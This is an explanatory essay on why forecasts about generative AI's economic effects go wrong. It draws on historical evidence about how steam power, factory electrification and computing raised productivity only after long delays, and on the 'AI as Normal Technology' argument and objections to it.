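# Why forecasts about generative AI go wrong, and what comparisons with steam power and electricity can tell us

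## What forecasts about generative AI are forecasts of

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other content on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers run huge amounts of text through the program and adjust the parameters until it predicts the next word well. At that point it can continue almost any passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, partly by asking people which of its answers they prefer and adjusting the parameters accordingly. The early models grew very fast. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) gives 117 million parameters for OpenAI's 2018 model and up to 175 billion for its 2020 model.

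The same generative AI model can draft a letter, fix a program or explain a tax form, so forecasters tend to compare it with older technologies that were widely used, especially the steam engine and electric power.

### Is generative AI a general-purpose technology?

Economists call technologies of that sort general-purpose technologies. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined them by three features: most sectors of the economy come to use them, they keep getting better and cheaper, and they prompt further inventions by the people who adopt them. These features reinforce one another. A new application brings in new users, whose spending funds improvements to the core technology, and those improvements make further applications worth trying.

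Estimates of how widely people use generative AI depend on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, and about 17% of them used AI of any kind in March 2026. The consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% four months earlier. Baily and colleagues attribute most of the gap to McKinsey's sample, which heavily over-represents large corporations. Among American workers, half told the pollster Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. Use is therefore already widespread but still fairly light, and it is heaviest where people write software. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

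Improvement is the mark least in doubt. Economists want stricter evidence than rising test scores, because output per hour rises only when the same inputs achieve more. The record is strong by that standard too. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and a $299 graphics chip from 2024 did some fifty times the computation of a $349 chip from 2007. The available text limits further gains, because developers used the richest material (encyclopaedias, scientific articles) early, and a model learns less per word from social media posts. So far developers have found other ways to improve models, such as letting them work for longer on each answer.

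ChatGPT was itself a further invention. People had reached OpenAI's earlier models through programming code or a specialist website, and a plain chat window changed who could use them. Coding assistants followed, and then agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers who use generative AI experiment more with unfamiliar libraries (ready-made packages of code) and try combinations that are new to the whole field as well as to themselves. This is some evidence for the third mark, but software is the trade closest to the people who build the models, so it may be a poor guide to hospitals or building sites.

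Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a working paper for the OECD, conclude that generative AI appears to show all three marks. Bresnahan was more cautious about the machine learning that came before it. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he described the early commercial applications as narrow but extremely profitable, and argued that AI would need some new innovations before it could spread across many sectors. DeSantis (2024), in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, points out that most research on such technologies looks backwards, because their effects can take decades to show; some economists doubt the concept altogether. Calling generative AI a general-purpose technology in 2026 is therefore a reasonable prediction about its future. The label doesn't specify when the effects will arrive or how large they will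 be, and most of the disagreement is about those two questions.

### Capability, adoption, use and effect

A forecast about generative AI can be about capability, adoption, use or effect, and people switch between these without noticing. Suppose a forecaster makes one prediction of each kind about lawyers. The capability forecast, about what a model can do when someone tests it, is that by the end of 2027 a model will draft an office lease that experienced property lawyers, judging blind, rate as highly as a colleague's. The adoption forecast, about how many people or firms have the technology and how much they use it, is that half of all law firms will pay for such a model by 2028. The use forecast, about what people use the technology for, is that lawyers will use it mainly to draft leases. The effect forecast, about what changes as a result, is that law firms will have a fifth fewer junior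 lawyers by 2030.

Suppose the capability and adoption forecasts come true, but the lawyers trust the model only with summaries of the other side's documents and with awkward emails, and still draft leases from the firm's old templates. The use forecast then fails. If cheaper legal work also brings in clients who used to manage without a lawyer, and the firms hire more juniors as a result, the effect forecast fails too. The effect forecast could also come true for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a slump in the property market that eliminates a fifth of the junior posts.

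Survey results can also be mistaken for forecasts of AI's effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports monthly forecasts from AI researchers, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The median expert expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The experts were not asked what would cause the change, so the difference is not an estimate of the jobs that AI will destroy, and Murphy and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

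A forecast of capability also has to specify how reliably a system must do a task and at what cost. Otherwise, a system that succeeds once in ten attempts, at any price, could count as capable. When the panel's organisers asked about the pace of progress to 2030, they counted an ability only if a system had it reliably, typically at the standard of a human professional, and at a computing cost no higher than that professional's pay. They also told panelists to disregard adoption, because regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using an AI system for work it could do.

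Keeping the four apart helps show where two people disagree. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and published the study. The groups differed widely on capability. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about what would happen to jobs if it could. They might still share a mistaken idea of how capability affects jobs.

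### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

AI has a long history of confident predictions that failed. In 1967, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) collects modern examples, choosing what its editors call the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had logged eleven, and five had come due. The one that came true was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

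One correct forecast in five proves rather little about hype. Suppose that in 2020 a hundred people each name the year in which a computer will pass some hard examination. Ten say 2023, ninety say 2035, and a computer passes in 2025. All hundred are wrong, but the ten made headlines, so their names go onto the list of failures when 2023 ends without a pass. The other ninety miss by ten years instead of two, but nobody records their mistake because "not before 2035" was never news. A list of famous failures selects forecasts for their boldness, so it will contain mostly forecasts that were too bold, whatever the typical forecaster believed.

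Scoring whole groups of forecasters gives quite a different picture. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people chosen for a strong record in past forecasting tournaments) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as Todd himself did in March 2025. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. These results are consistent with the ledger, because the famous misses come largely from company leaders. The ledger also mixes forecasts of different things. Its predictions about radiologists and about agents in the workforce concern jobs and adoption, and both could fail even if models improved faster than nearly everyone expected.

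The remedy is to record everyone's forecasts beforehand and score them all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does this for a survey that asked people to predict the year's advances. The people who choose to answer a survey may not be representative, but this method counts dull forecasts as much as exciting ones.

### Five views, and how experts divide

There are five competing views of how generative AI compares with earlier technologies. The first is that it will spread slowly, as electricity did. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) argues from history that the full effects of such a technology come only after a broad reorganisation of the economy. The second is that AI will follow the same pattern, but faster. Kishtainy also notes that computing raised productivity sooner than steam had, and that AI may be quicker than earlier general-purpose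 technologies. The third is that AI will bring a modest, one-time gain, like that from the light bulb. In the comparison drawn by Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, the light bulb permanently raised output per hour but did not leave it growing faster. The fourth is that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) take this view in *AI 2027*, and predict that within a decade superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. The fifth is that past technologies cannot tell us what people will use a new one for. The management writer Peter Drucker made a related point in 1969, observing that the effects of innovations are often indirect, and more by-products than main products.

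The expert panel has answered a question close to this dispute. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which grades technologies by their impact on society. Each panelist divided 100% of probability among the levels that AI as a whole, generative or otherwise, might reach by the end of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers from April and May 2026. The bottom row is 100% minus the sum of the upper three.

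| Level | Past examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: epoch-defining | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
| 8: technology of the century | electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower: of the decade, year or month | credit cards, the VCR | about 30% | about 35% |

The experts consider electricity the most likely match for AI's impact, but they still think it more likely than not that the impact will be larger or smaller than electricity's. The 11% they put on level 10, the top of the scale, deserves more attention than it usually gets. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, that 11% would account for about four fifths of the total expected impact. This is only an illustration, because Silver's scale is only roughly logarithmic.

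Opinion has moved upwards since the panel first answered the question in the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share whose likeliest level was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. The mean rose more among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and hardly changed among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts seem to have moved probability mainly out of the levels below "century". Their average chance of at least "century" was 63% in 2025, according to *Introducing LEAP*, and the 2026 figures add up to 70%, while the chance of at least "millennium" rose only from 32% to 35%, though the two rounds did not have exactly the same respondents. The organisers call the question "inherently subjective" and do not plan to resolve it, so the answers measure opinion and can't show who was right.

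The panel did not divide by profession either. Across its first three surveys, 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed significant differences, not much more than chance would produce. On the questions that asked for a range, individuals' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation and disagreement between them made up 51%.

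The reasons panelists gave in 2025 are more informative than the averages. Those who ranked AI high argued that intelligence is unlike anything earlier machines supplied, that AI will help to improve AI, and that people are adopting it faster than they adopted older technologies. Those who ranked it low often accepted the technical progress but doubted what would follow from it. One pointed out that a bottleneck holds back more as everything around it speeds up, as the Suez Canal would if world shipping suddenly multiplied, and guessed that the economy has thousands of bottlenecks that nobody has yet had reason to notice. Another wrote that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and computers took about 25, while the internet needed 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives.

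## How steam power and electricity changed production, and how long it took

Economic historians have measured such delays most closely for steam power in Britain and electric power in American factories. Both technologies took decades to raise productivity much. Steam was slow mainly because the engines cost too much to run, and electricity mainly because factories had to reorganize around the motors. Forecasters who consider only the length of these delays overlook their different causes.

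### Steam power stayed expensive for a long time

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and for decades engines of his design did little except pump water out of mines. They burned so much coal that few people without a coal mine could afford to run one. James Watt patented a far more economical engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), gives the coal needed for one horsepower as about 30 pounds with a Newcomen engine, 12.5 with Watt's, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 with those of the early twentieth. (The paper has these as pounds per year, which must be a slip for pounds per hour.)

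High pressure did most to make steam power cheap, but it arrived late. Arthur Woolf pioneered it in the early 1800s in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive enough to make saving it worthwhile. But high-pressure engines need strong, reliable boilers, and the engines weren't economical in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. After 1850, advances in the theory of heat explained why higher pressure saved coal, and engineers then worked much harder to increase it.

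Meanwhile steam had to compete with water wheels, which need no fuel. The table gives Crafts's figures for total horsepower in Britain and for the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, not adjusted for inflation. The costs are for a textile mill near cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine.

| | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam horsepower | 5,000 | 35,000 | 160,000 | 2,060,000 | 9,659,000 |
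| Water horsepower | 70,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 | 230,000 | 178,000 |
| Yearly cost of one steam horsepower | £33.5 | £20.4 | £20.4 | £8.0 | £4.0 (1910) |

In Britain, steam power matched water power only in 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, and water power kept growing after that. In the United States, steam didn't become cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services hardly used any.

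Railways spread much faster. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's national output.

Crafts used growth accounting to measure steam's effect on productivity. This method divides growth in output per worker into the part that comes from giving workers more equipment and a remainder, total factor productivity growth, that comes from getting more out of the same labour and equipment. Crafts calculated steam's contribution by taking the growth in steam capital per worker, weighted by that capital's share of national income, and adding the resources the economy saved as steam power became cheaper.

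The second part is easy to follow for 1870 to 1910. In constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year at the start and £4.0 at the end. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The full results, in percentage points a year, are these:

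| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam did almost nothing for British productivity during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. At its peak, it raised output per worker by about 8% over twenty years, and two thirds of that came from railways. Crafts gives the lag after Watt's engine as about 80 years in the working paper, but dates the peak to about 100 years after Watt in the *Economic Journal* version (Crafts 2004). Both figures fit the table, since the peak period began about 80 years after Watt's patent and ended about 100 years after it.

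These figures leave out spillovers, which are gains that steam made possible elsewhere in the economy but that earned its makers and owners nothing. Spillovers were probably small before 1850. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, so those advances weren't spillovers from steam. Later spillovers may have been larger. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and helped manufacturing to concentrate in large centres, and steamships made trade cheaper. Counting spillovers would make steam's estimated effect larger, but the effect would still come late.

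This result concerns steam alone. In a separate study, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004), Crafts found that technological change as a whole accounted for all of the acceleration in output per worker. Steam, the most famous new technology, was a small part of the reason Britain was becoming more productive.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Manufacturers who replaced a water wheel with a steam engine changed little else in the factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows from engineers' reports of the time that electrification eventually changed the buildings, the machines and the order of work. But electrification happened in stages, and the first stage left the factory floor as it was.

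In a steam-powered factory of about 1880, one engine turned a metal shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion from this "line shaft" to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Every shaft turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Longer shafts wasted more power, which was a reason to build several floors close to the engine. If the engine broke down, the whole factory stopped.

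Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, when central stations opened in London and New York, and a manufacturer probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. At first, factories usually replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. This method suited mills that wanted power from a distant river, as Taftville did. It also suited small firms, because small steam engines wasted a lot of coal.

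In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A foreman could stop one group of machines while the others ran, and a broken shaft stopped one workshop instead of the whole plant. Builders also gained some freedom in how they laid out factories. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company put up a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very hard to power with belts and shafts from a single engine. But inside each workshop the machines still stood in a line under a shaft.

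Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the best case cut total costs by about three quarters of 1%. A manufacturer with a working steam plant had little reason to replace it for such a small saving.

The last step, called unit drive, was to give every machine its own motor and remove the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at the same moment, so a shared motor can be fairly small, whereas a separate motor has to meet its own machine's peak.

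The gains came mostly from getting rid of the shafts. Electricity travels along a wire with little loss, so a factory no longer had to cluster around its engine and could spread out over a single storey. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, which made the buildings cheaper. Machines could stand in the order of the work, so materials moved from one to the next without doubling back. The clear space overhead allowed skylights and travelling cranes. Workers could set the speed of each machine more exactly, and managers could move or repair one machine without stopping the others.

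Although the many motors often cost more than the shafts they replaced, the new system could still save capital because materials passed through the factory faster, so the same buildings and machines produced more goods. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports of output gains of 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from enthusiasts speaking at engineers' meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but it was still much larger than the saving in coal. Samuel Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

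### Why electrification took forty years

The next table gives the share of American factories' machine-driving capacity that came from each source. The figures are from Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The later rows add up to less than 100% because the table leaves out steam turbines and internal combustion engines.

| Year | Steam engines | Water power | Electric motors |
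|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 52% | 48% | – |
| 1879 | 64% | 36% | – |
| 1889 | 78% | 21% | under 1% |
| 1899 | 81% | 13% | 5% |
| 1909 | 65% | 7% | 25% |
| 1919 | 39% | 3% | 53% |
| 1929 | 16% | 1% | 78% |

Seventeen years after Edison began selling power, motors made up only a twentieth of total capacity, and they took another twenty years to pass half. The table's figures include both motors that turned old line shafts and motors that drove a single machine, such as a lathe, and nobody collected data on which arrangement factories used. Devine infers from engineering debates, machine designs and the electricity supply that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common form only after the First World War. Because unit drive needs much more motor capacity, the 78% for 1929 probably overstates the share of the actual work that motors did.

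David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to existing factories. A steam-powered plant that still worked was worth keeping, and adding some motors to it brought few of the benefits of a new layout. The full benefits went mainly to firms building new factories, so the spread of unit drive depended on how fast industry built them.

Factory machines weren't ready for electric motors either, because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. This mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines, which did one job at nearly one speed.

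In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, often with steam engines. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper, and utilities had joined local networks into regional ones, partly because regulation had moved from town governments to the states, which made it easier to raise capital for large systems. Small firms that could never have afforded a generator could now use electric power. Some utilities also gave customers advice, because manufacturers needed help to get productivity gains from unit drive. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge.

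Managers' stubbornness doesn't explain the whole delay, because which system was better depended on the factory. In 1926, an engineer at General Electric, which made the motors, still found it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over those ten years, according to figures from the economist John Kendrick cited by Devine, manufacturing output rose by 64%, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital input rose by only 8%. In the two decades before, capital had grown considerably faster than output.

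The gains were also widespread. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital rose in nearly all industries, and it rose more in those that electrified more. Paul David's *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motor capacity.

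That is strong evidence that electrification mattered, but it leaves the other half unexplained. The link might also exaggerate the effect of the motors, since an industry that was growing for other reasons would have built new plants, which had motors.

David and Wright argue that technology alone doesn't explain the surge, and give equal weight to the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this immigration, and legislation in the early 1920s prevented it from resuming. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

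David and Wright found that the industries where output per worker rose most also did best on output per unit of capital. If higher wages had simply led employers to replace workers with machines, those industries should have done worst. David and Wright suggest instead that higher wages and electrification reinforced each other. One stoppage could disrupt a fast-moving electrified plant, so reliable long-term employees were worth more there, and workers with their own motors could specialise and use more judgement.

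Henry Ford's assembly methods also spread quickly in the 1920s, partly because Ford published the details, and investment was high. Both depended on electricity to varying degrees, so it's hard to say how much of the surge would have happened without electric motors.

The economists Ristuccia and Solomou use early electrification to challenge the idea that a general-purpose technology must raise productivity growth over the long term. Electricity is a good test because it is widely accepted as a general-purpose technology.

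### Computers and Solow's remark

In the summer of 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had spent heavily on computers, yet total factor productivity, which had grown by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, grew by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives these figures and sorts the explanations into three kinds. The statistics may have missed real gains, enthusiasts may have oversold computers, or the gains may have been real but would take much longer to arrive than people expected.

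David had favoured the third explanation since 1989, mainly because of electricity. An observer in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about electric motors, and the surge in productivity came twenty years later. By the time David was writing in 2000, American productivity growth had begun to recover. Crafts's working paper gives the following estimates for American business outside farming, by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve. The figures are in percentage points a year.

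| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Part due to computing and telecoms | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |

On this accounting, computing and telecoms explain all of the acceleration after 1995, although Oliner and Sichel didn't try to adjust for the late-1990s boom. More surprisingly, the first column shows that while Solow was looking for the computer age in the statistics, computing was already contributing half of all growth in output per hour, and more than steam had contributed at its peak. Everything else was growing slowly. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) had already concluded that computing's contribution was relatively large before 1995, and the later working paper suggests that the real paradox may be why people expected so much of it.

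Part of the gap between computing and steam arises because American statisticians count a better computer as a larger quantity of computing, while the steam figures measure only horsepower. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution is still larger than steam's in its best period.

In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer treatment of the parallel between computers and electricity, David warned that the analogy would have many limitations if people took it too literally, and did not offer electricity as a timetable for computers. The paper stressed the "contingent, path-dependent nature" of such transitions, meaning that their outcomes depend on events and earlier choices and could have been different. The 2000 paper also warns that new skills, forms of organisation and regulations usually take decades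 to develop, with no guarantee that the overall effect will be good in the meantime. Firms can put large sums into methods that turn out not to work. Measured productivity may even fall while they reorganise, a dip that economists now call the productivity J-curve.

These warnings limit what anyone can infer from a slow start. Electric motors in 1900 and computers in 1987 both looked disappointing but later raised productivity. A technology that was never going to raise productivity would have looked much the same at that stage, and nobody would now cite it as a precedent.

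### What the cases share, and where they differ

Steam, electricity and computing all improved enormously after people first bought them, and the measured contribution of each stayed small while it made up a small part of the economy's equipment. By Crafts's figures, steam engines and railways together earned about 3.3% of British national income in 1850–1870, almost a century after Watt. Computing and telecoms equipment earned the same share of American business income in 1974–1990. Given how much computing equipment there was, its contribution did not come late.

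Older equipment also stayed in use because water wheels were cheap to run and keeping an existing steam-powered factory cost less than building a new one.

The lag seems to have shortened, from about 80 years for steam to about 40 for electricity and apparently less for computing, but these figures depend heavily on the starting date. Steam's lag is about 140 years if counted from Newcomen's engine to steam's best period. Electricity's 40 years are counted from the first commercial power stations, although practical generators existed about a decade earlier. Three cases are also too few to establish a trend. Economists who have measured adoption lags across many technologies have better evidence on whether lags are getting shorter.

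The delays in adopting steam and electricity differed more in their causes than in their timing. In 1800, a mill owner was usually right to stay with water power because steam cost too much. Better engines later made steam cheap enough, and mills could adopt it with few changes to the floor. Manufacturers in 1900 could already buy good electric motors, but they waited a long time for new buildings, redesigned machines, cheap power from utilities and managers who knew how to use them. Faster technical progress would have shortened the delay for steam a great deal, but the delay for electricity only partly, for example by bringing cheaper power stations sooner.

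The gains also came from different parts of the economy. Two thirds of steam's contribution at its peak came from railways, an industry that hardly anyone foresaw when steam engines were pumping water out of mines. Electricity's gains in the 1920s were spread across nearly every branch of manufacturing but were much weaker elsewhere. Total factor productivity rose by 76% over the decade in manufacturing, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming. Over 40% of computing's measured contribution in 1996–2001 came from producers getting better at making the equipment, which didn't depend on customers reorganising their work.

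## The view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did

Manufacturers could buy good electric motors long before they had rebuilt their factories around them. Some writers expect AI to follow the same course, with models improving quickly while the economy takes decades to change. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

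Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the "normal" in their title doesn't mean minor. They mean that people and institutions will largely determine how AI changes society, as they did with earlier technologies, and they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They offer this as the median outcome, without probabilities, and leave military AI out of the analysis.

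### Four stages from a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the development of AI from its spread. In development, invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation then turns those methods into products. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the spread of AI into two stages. In early adoption, people start using a product and learn to use it well. In adaptation, organisations, laws and social norms change to suit it. The slides give an example of each stage, a measure of it and the limits on its speed.

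| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | language models | benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems | researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | an AI code editor | trials that give the tool to some people and not to others | unreliability, and the last steps to a finished product |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps with AI | surveys | the time people need to learn, and safety |
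| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | economic statistics | changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limits on invention, because they think economic effects would be gradual even if research went arbitrarily fast. They still doubt that research will go that fast, noting that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades while other ideas were in fashion. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

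Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took a few hours to become better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions, producing better data to improve the software again. This took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. Developers face a milder version of the problem in ordinary office work. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so developers may have to learn it sector by sector or even firm by firm. Privacy rules can also stop them from pooling what they learn.

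So the later stages feed back into the earlier ones, because developers need users to find out what goes wrong. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, identifies this as the main contrast with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in a laboratory.

Early adoption takes time because people have to change their habits and discover where a tool fails. People working in fields where errors do serious harm are also cautious about anything they can't easily check. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about fifty uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

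Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many parties to act together. Factory owners could at least redesign their own buildings for electric motors, but modernising air traffic control requires coordination among many organisations. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are enormous and obvious.

### A sepsis model in a hospital

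Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want a model that warns of it. Inventing such a model is the easy part. Researchers train it on old patient records and show that it can pick out the patients who later developed sepsis.

Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a product to predict sepsis. The model looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure partly to one of the model's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This input predicts sepsis very well in old records because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. But a warning is useful only before they suspect it, when they haven't yet prescribed the antibiotics.

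Duke University's emergency department piloted a tool called Sepsis Watch. Clinicians at Duke chose the variables, and the data included over 32 million points. The tool could flag a patient as at risk but couldn't explain why. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the pilot lasted two and a half years, and fitting such a tool into clinical care required "repair work", which included creating new practices within the existing routine. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, a study of how a sepsis tool was developed in an emergency department, Elish (2018) warned that hype about AI distracts from these mundane matters, which affect whether staff adopt a technology.

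Adaptation would come after a successful pilot. The hospital would have to decide who answers alerts at night, and whether a nurse may start treatment in response to one. Courts would have to settle who is liable when a doctor overrules a correct warning. Regulators would have to decide how much the maker may change the model without new approval.

These sepsis models only estimate a risk, and generative AI can skip some of the steps. A doctor can describe a case to a chatbot without the hospital buying anything. Yet in surveys by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use these figures in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* as evidence of slow change in serious uses. The 2024 figure is now two years old, and models have improved much since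 then.

### The argument and the objections to it

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as stating a worldview, but its economic argument comes down to four premises:

1. AI affects the economy when people adopt it, and not when a model becomes capable.
2. The adoption that matters has to wait for changes in organisations, law and safety practice.
3. With earlier general-purpose technologies, those changes were slow.
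4. Nothing about AI removes the need for them.

If all four are true, the large effects will take decades, however fast the models improve.

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, challenged the link between AI's effects and its adoption in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025). She argued that explosive consequences could begin in one place, such as crime, where people won't wait for regulators, even if cautious fields such as medicine and law delayed AI's spread to the last jobs. AI companies might also use their systems mainly to speed up their own research, so that outsiders notice little until very late. Narayanan replied that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies, because much of the learning has to come from deployment.

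Kapoor and Narayanan accept Cotra's point about misuse, writing in a May 2026 post that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. The argument about slow adoption therefore applies to AI's economic effects and gives no reason to worry less about cyberattacks or engineered diseases.

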